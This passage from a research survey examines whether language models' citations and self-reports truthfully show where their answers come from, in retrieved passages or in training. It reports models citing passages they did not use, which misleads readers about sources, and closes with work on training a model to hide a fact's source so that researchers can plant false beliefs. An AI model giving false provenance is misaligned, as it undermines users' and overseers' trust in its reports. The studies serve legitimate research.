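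This limits the experiments' use in practice, because the context usually agrees with what the model learned. Augenstein reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in documents that real searches retrieve, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject their context. A developer could change the figure in a retrieved page and run the question again, as some tests of citations do, but the result would only suggest what happened in the original run. If the page gives 78 °C and the model had already learned that figure, the agent can honestly record that the page supports the figure, but not that the figure came from the page.

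## Citations to passages the model did not use

Many question-answering systems follow each claim with a numbered citation to a retrieved passage. If the laboratory agent writes "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C [2]", a researcher will probably assume that the figure came from passage 2. But the agent could have recalled the figure from its weights and then cited a passage that happened to agree.

### Correct and faithful citations

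Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also retrieved for the question and had a causal effect on the statement. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, a correct citation is a corroborative attribution, and a faithful one is also contributive.

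Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents. One says that the capital is Berlin, and the other says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital, the citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model used that document. If the model answered from memory and then picked the document that agreed, it would produce the same text, but the citation would be post-rationalised. A model could also answer from memory and cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it. That citation is wrong as well as unfaithful, but a reader can find the mistake by opening the document. Wallat and colleagues think that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation.

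Some systems write the whole answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful. Others read the retrieved documents first and write the citations as part of the answer. Those citations may be faithful, and the definition suggests two tests. If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to another document should not change it, and changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change either the answer or the way the model reaches it.

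### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant text to a document changes what Command R+ cites. Command R+ is a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They copied a short phrase from a cited claim in the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document and 57% of the time when it was a relevant one that the model had previously left uncited.

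Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added part of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

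They also added a control that the original test lacked. The model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract that rate:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In the main version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. The control removes those words, which restores the original prompt. The model always took the most probable next word, so it gives its original answer and the control rate is zero by construction. The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for some other sentence. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages 100% of the time without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them that way, and 79%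 to 90% of the time after planting. Without the control, the second figure would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalisation.

The table gives the attributable rate in the main version, as a percentage of cited claims. The other three models are search agents trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
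|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers did not measurably improve the citations. This is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the reward. Only R-Search's rate on RAGTruth differed statistically significantly from the base model's, and it was 3 points worse. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so a small improvement remains possible. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the developers had trained the agents to run their own searches. An agent might cite more faithfully when it has chosen what to read.

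The test shows that a citation can follow the wording of a claim, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the weights. The model may well have read Ledger's name in the article on Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that some of the moved citations may be defensible, since the cartoon summary contains some of the claim's words after planting and the instructions told the model to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how many citations this applies to.

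A study of one model's activations suggests why a few words might be enough to prompt a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, and copied activations between the two runs. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the decision to cite depended heavily on whether "Uganda" also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences, although one would expect them to be decisive if the model cited documents because it had taken its answer from them. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel to answering. They didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so this is still a hypothesis, and they studied only one model with one document at a time.

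### Replacing a fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often the answer itself comes from memory. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, adapts the entity substitution that Longpre and colleagues used to create knowledge conflicts:

1. Find a value, usually a date or another number, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. Skip the case if the value also appears in the question.
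2. Replace the value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Label the claim "contextual" if the model now gives the false value and "parametric" if it repeats the original one. If it gives neither, discard the case.

Abbas and colleagues applied this to five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and to Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 questions from the ASQA dataset, with five retrieved passages per question. The table covers the answers that received a label.

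| Model | Parametric claims | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models tended to answer from memory more often, although the differences among the three largest are less certain. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest in size.

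The two smallest models often left out citations. The other four cited between 89% and 100% of their parametric claims, about as often as they cited contextual ones, so a reader could tell almost nothing about where an answer came from by whether it had a citation. For example, after the substitution the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. A reader could catch this error by opening them, but with unedited passages the citations would look sound even though the model had not used the passages.

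These are 2024 models, but newer ones also cite pages that don't support their claims. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, so an answer recalled from the weights would usually be out of date. They counted a citation as unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer. When every model received the same search results, the share of answers with an unfaithful citation ranged from 1.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 9.4% (Qwen3-8B). Unfaithful citations were concentrated in outdated answers. When the prompt asked for a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones.

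One reason may be that the models often did not open the pages they cited. When Luna used its own live search, it answered from the short extracts in the search results alone 54% of the time. Across the models that received the same search results, answers written without opening a page were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Abbas and colleagues. Walters and colleagues could detect the problem only when the answer contradicted the cited page, so they could not count cases in which a model answered from memory and cited a page that agreed. An outdated answer also may not have come from the weights. For example, Luna named PayPal's former chief executive as the current one and cited an old article on the company's site, which could have been the source of the name.

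### How much the measured rate depends on the method

The share of parametric claims depends on how far the false value is from the true one. For dates, Abbas and colleagues tried three distances:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that reads that a 1977 film came out in 1817 has good reason to reject the passage, so rejecting it doesn't show that the model is careless about its sources. Abbas and colleagues accept that their method measures resistance to contradicting evidence rather than provenance. The two are closest when the false value is plausible, so 4.6% and 8.5% are probably the best estimates for these two models.

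Qwen2.5-7B's rate also rose from 5.4% when the prompt had no worked examples of cited answers to 12.6% when it had four. Varying the number of retrieved passages between one and ten made no clear difference.

An early version of the experiment replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title, a mistake that could affect any study of this kind. If a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, the model could read 2016 in the heading, and the program would record that it had answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the problem when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles and skipping cases where the value appeared in the question cut the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The uncorrected rates had looked reliable because they were fairly similar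 across datasets.

In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value from the passages, stated the value it had learned, and wrote that the source looked wrong. The original labels did not allow for this response, and the main results count these claims as contextual. Leaving them out would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. This response is close to the best possible one for an agent that keeps provenance records, but the smaller models almost never produced it.

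### Why checking for support did no better than chance

The usual automatic check on a citation is an entailment test. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, scores how well the cited passage supports the claim. A low score might mean that the citing model answered from memory.

Abbas and colleagues compared this and other detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen parametric claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen contextual one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The entailment test averaged 0.51 across the six models, and three other entailment models did little better.

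Abbas and colleagues explain that post-rationalised citations arise when a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim and the test detects nothing. This explanation is right about ordinary use. If the agent recalls 78 °C and cites a page that gives 78 °C, the page supports the claim as well as if the agent had copied the figure from it.

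That cannot fully explain the experiment, however, because there the entailment model was given the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 parametric cases but in 96.5% of the contextual ones, so searching the passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model missed the contradictions and on average gave the parametric claims slightly more support. It was apparently also poor at detecting a changed number in a passage that was otherwise on the right subject. A better entailment model might do well on these edited passages, but it would still fail on ordinary ones, where the passage and the citing model's memory agree.

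*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness in a test of scientific question answering, and concludes that the model relied mainly on pretrained knowledge when the retrieved text was noisy. The score measures whether the cited text supports the answer. A low score can suggest that a model answered from memory, but it doesn't establish this, because a model that misread a passage, or used one passage and cited another, could also score badly.

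### What deleting passages can reveal

Context attribution methods try to measure what the entailment test leaves out, which is whether a part of the prompt affected the answer. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, does this by deleting random sets of sentences from the context. After each deletion, it calculates the probability $f(v)$ that the model would still give its original answer. Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still present and 0 if not. ContextCite then fits a simple formula to the results:

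$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. A large positive weight means deleting the sentence makes the answer much less likely. The fitting procedure assumes that only a few sentences matter and sets most weights to zero, so it needs relatively few deletions. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite did no better than chance at distinguishing Qwen2.5-7B's parametric claims from its contextual ones (AUROC 0.507). Cohen-Wang and colleagues had expected that if a statement came from pretraining, ContextCite would attribute it to no part of the context. ContextCite does work well for some purposes, such as finding instructions that an attacker has hidden in the context. When the model had followed such instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest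 influence more than 95% of the time.

Deleting a passage may not show whether the model used it, because an answer can have more than one sufficient source. If five pages give the boiling point of ethanol, deleting one has little effect on the answer because the other four remain. If the model also learned the figure in pretraining, deleting all five may have little effect, even if the model read 78 °C from the first page.

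Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then asked them questions with a context of three passages from that set and three from documents the models had not been trained on. They adapted ContextCite and three similar methods to label each passage as already learned or new, but none could do so reliably. Passages that supported the answer could get low scores because the model had already learned their content.

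Trinh and colleagues treat such low scores as errors. That seems too harsh if the scores are meant to measure whether a passage made a difference, because the model might have given the same answer without it. But irrelevant passages also get low scores, so a system that discards low-scoring passages could discard the best evidence for a claim along with them. Faster methods do not help, because they estimate the same effect. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), for example, studies how few calls to the model are needed to estimate the effect of deleting each passage.

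### Comparing the model with and without the passages

The best detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested ran the model once with the passages and once without, and compared its next-token probabilities only at the point in the answer where the disputed value appears.

Suppose the laboratory agent's model gives "78" a probability of 0.95 without the pages and 0.98 with them. The natural logarithm of the probability rises by only 0.03, so the pages added almost no information. For an obscure compound, the probability of the correct figure might go from 0.02 to 0.97, which raises the logarithm by 3.9. A claim whose probability barely changes is more likely to be parametric. Abbas and colleagues' main detector applied the same logic to the change in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across the alternatives.

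| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of deleting or keeping passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

Looking at one point in a sentence helps because only one of its dozen or so tokens is in dispute. In "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C", the passages also affect how likely the model is to write "boils" or "about", which obscures their effect on the disputed token.

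Nearly all the useful information came from the run without passages. In five of the six models, confidence in the value while the passages were present predicted nothing. The smallest model made only six parametric claims, so its result is hard to interpret. Once a passage gives the value, a model is confident in it whether or not it already knew it. A program that watches only the output probabilities as the agent writes its answer would therefore miss the signal. Abbas and colleagues did not test detectors that read the model's hidden states.

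In practice the detector would also have to find the suspicious value. When Abbas and colleagues made it score every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and take the most suspicious one, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### When flagging a citation would pay

A system could use such a detector to attach a warning, such as "possibly answered from memory", to suspicious citations. To judge whether this would help, Abbas and colleagues define provenance honesty as the share of claims whose origin the system presents truthfully. If a system cites every claim, only its contextual claims count as honest, so Qwen2.5-7B scores $1 - 0.082 = 0.918$ before any warnings are added. Correct warnings raise the score, and false ones lower it.

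Suppose the system flags $n$ claims, and a fraction $p$ of them really are parametric. This fraction is the detector's precision. The flags correct $pn$ labels and spoil $(1-p)n$ labels that were right. If missing a parametric claim costs $c$ times as much as a false flag, the net benefit is

$$c\,pn - (1-p)n = n\,\bigl[p(1+c) - 1\bigr]$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, $c = 1$ and more than half the flags must be right for flagging to help. No model reached that precision on the main dataset. The best in the experiment was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, a hundred flags would correct 45 labels and spoil 55, leaving ten more wrong labels than before.

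A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 can still have low precision because parametric claims are rare. If 80 of 1,000 claims are parametric, a detector of roughly this quality might flag half of them, along with 13% of the other 920. That gives 40 correct flags and about 120 false ones, a precision of 25%.

The conclusion changes if a false source is worse than an unnecessary warning, which seems likely for an agent that keeps provenance records. A false flag makes a reader spend time checking a sound citation, while a missed one leaves a false statement in the record. At $c = 3$ the break-even precision is only 25%, and a hundred flags at 0.45 precision have a net benefit of $3 \times 45 - 55 = 80$. Abbas and colleagues found that flagging would then reduce the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by between 0% and 7% for the other five models. At $c = 5$ the reduction for Qwen2.5-14B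 reached 46%, but the system had to flag 35% of all claims. Readers might well start to ignore that many warnings, since more than half would be false.

### What the model knew and what it used

A more accurate version of this detector might not solve the problem, because the detector measures whether the model knew the value well enough to produce it without the passages, not whether the model used that knowledge.

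Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value unaided for 220 of the 425 claims. When Abbas and colleagues edited the passages, the model kept its own value for 29 of those 220 and followed the passages for the other 191. Of the 205 claims whose values it could not produce unaided, only 6 were parametric. The model was therefore more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it could produce the value unaided. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.65 on these claims, where it is most important to determine whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

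The 191 claims also make the headline rates harder to interpret. Like the conflict experiments, they show what the model did when the passages contradicted its memory, but not which source it used in the original run, when the two agreed. The true share of answers from memory in ordinary use could be well above 8.2%.

A model can also use a passage only partly. Walters and colleagues gave models a prompt that named a footballer's old club, followed by a current Wikipedia page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B answered with the old club, the new one ranked higher in some of the upper layers before the old one overtook it in the last few. The page affected the calculation but did not determine the answer. A page can presumably also slightly strengthen an answer that the model would have given anyway. Wallat's definition requires only that the document had a causal effect on the statement, so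 a citation to such a page might count as faithful, although few readers would say that the answer came from it.

Comparing the model's answers with and without the passages is still useful for a provenance record. If the laboratory agent asks its model for the boiling point without the pages and gets the same figure, it can honestly write "Page 2 gives 78 °C, and the model gives the same figure without it". If the model cannot recall the figure for an obscure compound without the page, the agent has much better grounds for saying that the figure came from the page.

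It is unclear how far these results extend to current systems. The detector needs token probabilities with and without the passages. The leading closed models do not expose these, so Abbas and colleagues tested only open models with up to 14 billion weights. Their method also works only when the answer and the passages share a date or another number that can be replaced, so it cannot test explanations or arguments. About 70% of ASQA answers met this condition, but only 17% and 22% did on two other datasets, which yielded just four and three parametric claims.

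The labels are also imperfect. Between 19% and 24% of cases received no label, and nobody knows whether those claims came from memory more often than the rest. In a check of 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B, the automatic label matched the majority view of three human annotators 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program labelled the answer contextual but the annotators thought it came from memory. Most of those answers followed the edited passage while objecting to it.

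## Whether a model can tell where its own answer came from

People can usually tell whether they saw something or only imagined it, an ability psychologists call reality monitoring. In the standard account, from Marcia Johnson and colleagues, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, rather than looking up a stored label. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. The inference often fails. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) cites word-pair experiments in which people tended to mistake words they had imagined for words they had seen.

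A language model has no stored source labels either, so something similar might work for it. Reading 78 °C from a page and recalling it from the weights may produce different activations, even if the answer is the same. A separate program could look for that difference, or the model could report the source when someone asks. Either method would help most when the page and the model's memory agree, a case that changing or deleting passages cannot settle.

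### Detecting pages the model has seen before

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, built a detector on this idea and called it Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM). It runs the model with a passage in the prompt and again without it, then compares the activations at the last token. For each of 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, it calculates

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\; v_\ell \rangle$$

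Here $h_\ell^{c}$ and $h_\ell^{0}$ are the activations of layer $\ell$ with and without the passage, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which their difference varies most across a sample of 100 passages. The angle brackets denote a dot product, so the result is a single number that measures how far the passage moved the activations in that direction. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's pretraining data.

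CRM's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 on nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Detectors that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60, barely better than guessing.

CRM predicts whether the model has seen a passage before, not whether the model used it. Suppose page 2 of the laboratory agent's search results was in the pretraining corpus. A perfect version of CRM would flag page 2 even if the model had copied the boiling point from it. It would not flag a page written last week, even if the model ignored that page and recalled 78 °C from its weights. Yu and colleagues describe earlier exposure as making recall possible, and say that CRM cannot certify the source of any individual answer.

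### Whether the detector only recognises old pages

It is also doubtful whether CRM detects exposure. The main test set, WikiMIA, labels Wikipedia passages by date, counting older ones as seen and newer ones as unseen. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a passage's words often reveal which group it belongs to. Their program used only those words, with no language model, and identified 94.7% of the older passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The best published detector that did use a model had identified 43.2%.

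A model's activations carry a lot of information about the words it is reading, so CRM's classifier could be separating old passages from new ones without detecting any trace of training. Yu and colleagues' checks don't rule this out. They matched seen and unseen passages by topic, which changed the scores by less than 0.06, but two passages about elections can be years apart. They also shuffled the labels, and the scores fell to chance. This shows that the classifier wasn't merely overfitting, but shuffling breaks the link with dates as well as the link with training. The poor scores of the text-probability detectors don't rule it out either, because those detectors measure only how predictable a passage is and ignore which words it contains.

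The "unseen" passages may not have been new to the models. Yu and colleagues say the passages date from after February 2018, but Das and colleagues say January 2023. All nine models came out in 2024, so they had almost certainly trained on many of the passages if the earlier date is right, and may have trained on some even if the later one is.

On another test set, MIMIR, which takes both groups from the Wikipedia portion of a single corpus, CRM scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to a confound between membership and the text's source, but such a confound would normally raise a classifier's score by giving it an extra clue. It seems more likely that dates no longer separated the two groups, or that the models had seen both. CRM scored 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, a set of book extracts, but the unseen books in that set all date from 2023 or later, and Das and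 colleagues' word-based program scored 0.91 on it.

A smaller problem is that the 100 passages used to choose the directions $v_\ell$ were also among the 250 used to evaluate CRM. This probably had little effect on the main results, because Yu and colleagues chose those directions without using the labels that mark which passages the model had seen. In a variant of CRM, however, they did use the labels, which raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B from 0.825 to 0.969. Some of that gain probably comes from testing on the same passages whose labels were used to choose the directions.

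### A probe trained on one source at a time

Brink and colleagues came closer to detecting which source a model used. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could recall names in them without seeing the passage. If the model could recall a name, they deleted every mention of it, so that the model could complete a sentence such as "The town is called" only from memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from the model's activations whether it had recalled the name or read it.

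The best probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of case. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explains only part of the result. Without retraining, the probes also outperformed an earlier method on prompts that contradicted the model's memory.

However, in each example used to train the probes, the model had only one usable source. A probe could therefore have learned to detect whether the answer appears in the prompt, or whether the model knows the subject well. When the agent has a page that gives the boiling point of ethanol, the answer is in the prompt and the model also knows the subject well, so the two signals suggest different sources. The probe would still name a source, but nobody could check whether it was right, because nobody knows which source the model used.

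### Signs of when a model learned a fact

Activations may also hold information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with made-up ones, and split the people into six groups. They then trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama on each group in turn. A probe could distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on. The effect remained after controlling for the size of the activations and the model's confidence.

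The signal depends on how much training a group received as well as when, so it is not a pure timestamp. Training on a group for three times as long pushed its activations towards the "recent" end, and so did training on an old group again. The signal also weakened once the training data was no longer in order. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% (guessing would give 50%).

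The signal was much weaker for individual training examples. When each person appeared in both of two stages and only the questions differed, a probe could identify the stage of a question about 60% of the time. After mixed training, it could no longer identify the stage. Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so pretraining is more like the mixed training than like six separate stages.

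*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked the effect of a single document on OLMo 2 models by inserting a copy at a known point in pretraining and comparing the result with a control model that never saw it. For the earliest documents, only about 21% of the initial effect survived to the end of training, compared with 82% for the latest. Yet the remaining effect was about the same size whenever the document appeared, because the learning rate is low late in training and later documents have a smaller initial effect. The size of the effect in a finished model is therefore almost no help in working out when the model saw the document.

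A signal of training order might one day let an agent distinguish what its model learned in pretraining from what developers added later. That would be more specific than the label "from training", but it would identify only the training stage, not the source document.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model to state which of two stages a name came from. It answered correctly 79.8% of the time for names left out of that extra training. So a model can learn to put this kind of information into words, but the researchers had to teach it with thousands of examples whose correct answers they knew, and nobody has those answers for ordinary pretrained knowledge.

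### Remembering who supplied a word

Ranjan and colleagues gave six open models the word-pair task that psychologists use on people. In some trials the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. In others the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

| When the model had to answer | Correct for the user's words | Correct for its own words |
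|---|---|---|
| Immediately after each pair | From about chance to 100%, depending on the model | 100% |
| After a whole block of pairs | 76% | 38% |
| After a whole block, with corrections as it went | 57% | 57% |

After a delay, the models mostly attributed their own words to the user, and people err in the same direction. Corrections removed the difference between the two averages but didn't make the models more accurate overall. One small model began to swap the two sources. In the delayed tests, the models' confidence had no detectable relation to whether they were right.

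These results matter for agents that write their own memories, because the laboratory agent could suggest that batch 12 is pure and later remember the researcher telling it so. But the experiment doesn't test whether a model can separate context from weights. By the time of the delayed test, the conversation contained both kinds of word and showed who had written each one. A short program could have answered every question correctly by reading the transcript, so asking the model is the wrong method for this kind of provenance.

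### What it takes to show introspection

The transcript can't show whether the model read 78 °C or recalled it. A self-report can help only if it depends on something inside the model that the text doesn't reveal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this privileged access and treat it as a minimum requirement for introspection. They also require the model to represent something about its own internal states, because ordinary tasks use those states too. For example, a model can judge whether a review is positive by reading the answer off its activations, without introspecting.

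Singh and colleagues applied the first requirement to a study close to the subject of provenance. In that study, models were given a prompt that contradicted something they had learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France, and had to predict how strongly their activations favoured one of the two beliefs. They did better than chance, which looked like knowledge of their own internal conflict. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the input representations of just two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

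| Model | Which belief's strength it predicts | The model's accuracy | The classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The learned one | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | The one in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The learned one | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The one in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier matched or beat the models every time, although it had more examples to learn from. The models may have been introspecting, but they could also have guessed from the names alone, much as a person might guess that a friend knows the capital of France without knowing how the friend remembers it.

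*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no clear evidence that a model's answers about which sentences are grammatical match its own word probabilities better than they match a similar model's. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better.

The best-known positive evidence comes from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added a pattern representing some concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought, which they sometimes did. This meets the first requirement, since the prompt text was the same with and without the injection. Lindsey interprets the result cautiously, saying the most prosaic explanation is that the models have several narrow mechanisms, each supporting one such ability, rather than a general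 view of their own thoughts.

Later work suggests that the ability is narrower still. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models often detected something odd but could not identify it. Their wrong guesses favoured common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as tampering with their activations, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have detected that their state was unusual but not where the disturbance came from, which a provenance label would have to record.

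A model can also fail to report something that is easy to read from its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3 32B read nine short sentences while the researchers altered its activations for one of them. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model identified it 89.6% of the time, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered the activations a few layers later. A developer who can read a model's activations may therefore learn more from a probe than from asking the model.

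### What a report of "context" or "knowledge" depends on

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked the question that matters for a provenance record. Four open models read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to say whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from their own knowledge. The instructions told them to use the document if it was relevant. For the capital of France, the typical results were:

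| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

These reports look sensible, but a model could produce them by checking afterwards whether the document contains its answer, which would make them no better than a text search. Afendulev and colleagues tested this by editing the model's cache, which stores numbers for each processed token so that later tokens can use them. After the model had answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the cache of an irrelevant document. The model could quote the new document, but it still reported "context" every time.

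They then took two runs with the same question and answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. The reported source changed to match the run the cache came from in 100% of cases, in all four models. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing.

The report therefore depends on a trace the model left in its cache while answering, as well as on the text in its context. At least for this task, this answers the objection that input cues explain everything. It doesn't show that the model represents its own states in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues require, since the trace could be a by-product of reading a relevant document.

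The trace also seems to be connected to how the model answers. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues estimated a direction in the cache that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. They then shifted the cache along this direction while the model answered a question with a false document. Between 51% and 73% of answers in Qwen3-8B, and between 71% and 85% in OLMo-3-7B, switched to the source that the instructions did not favour. Random changes of the same size switched far fewer answers.

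These results don't establish that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model had given the answer and the report they expected, so the 100% figure is evidence about what can change a report, not about how often reports are right. More importantly, the trace could indicate either that a relevant document was available or that the model used it, and the experiments don't separate the two. When the document gives the answer "Paris" and the model already knows it, the model reports "context", which may be true, but it may instead have recalled the answer while the document was in view.

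The accuracy of a model's self-descriptions may also depend on details of training that don't show in its ordinary work. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters whose preferences the researchers had set at random. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Partway through training, the preferences revealed by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the ones the researchers had set, but its own descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. With three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Judged by their choices alone, the two versions would have seemed fairly similar, but only the later one gave descriptions worth trusting.

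Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to tell such models apart by examining their weights. They measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The two patterns were more alike in models with accurate descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. The method might eventually help show which source reports are connected to the process that produces the answer, but so far it has worked only for preferences that the researchers trained into the models.

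### Training a model not to name its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models to hide where a fact came from. Safety researchers sometimes want a model under test to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it. They usually train it on many synthetic documents that assume the false fact is true, but each new set of facts requires another round of training. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would treat any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as something it had always known.

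They generated about ten thousand false facts and had language models write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated these facts as true. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each one. Afterwards they put new false facts in the tag and asked the model questions that depended on them. For example, they put in the tag that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked for help with a travel guide to Canada's capital.

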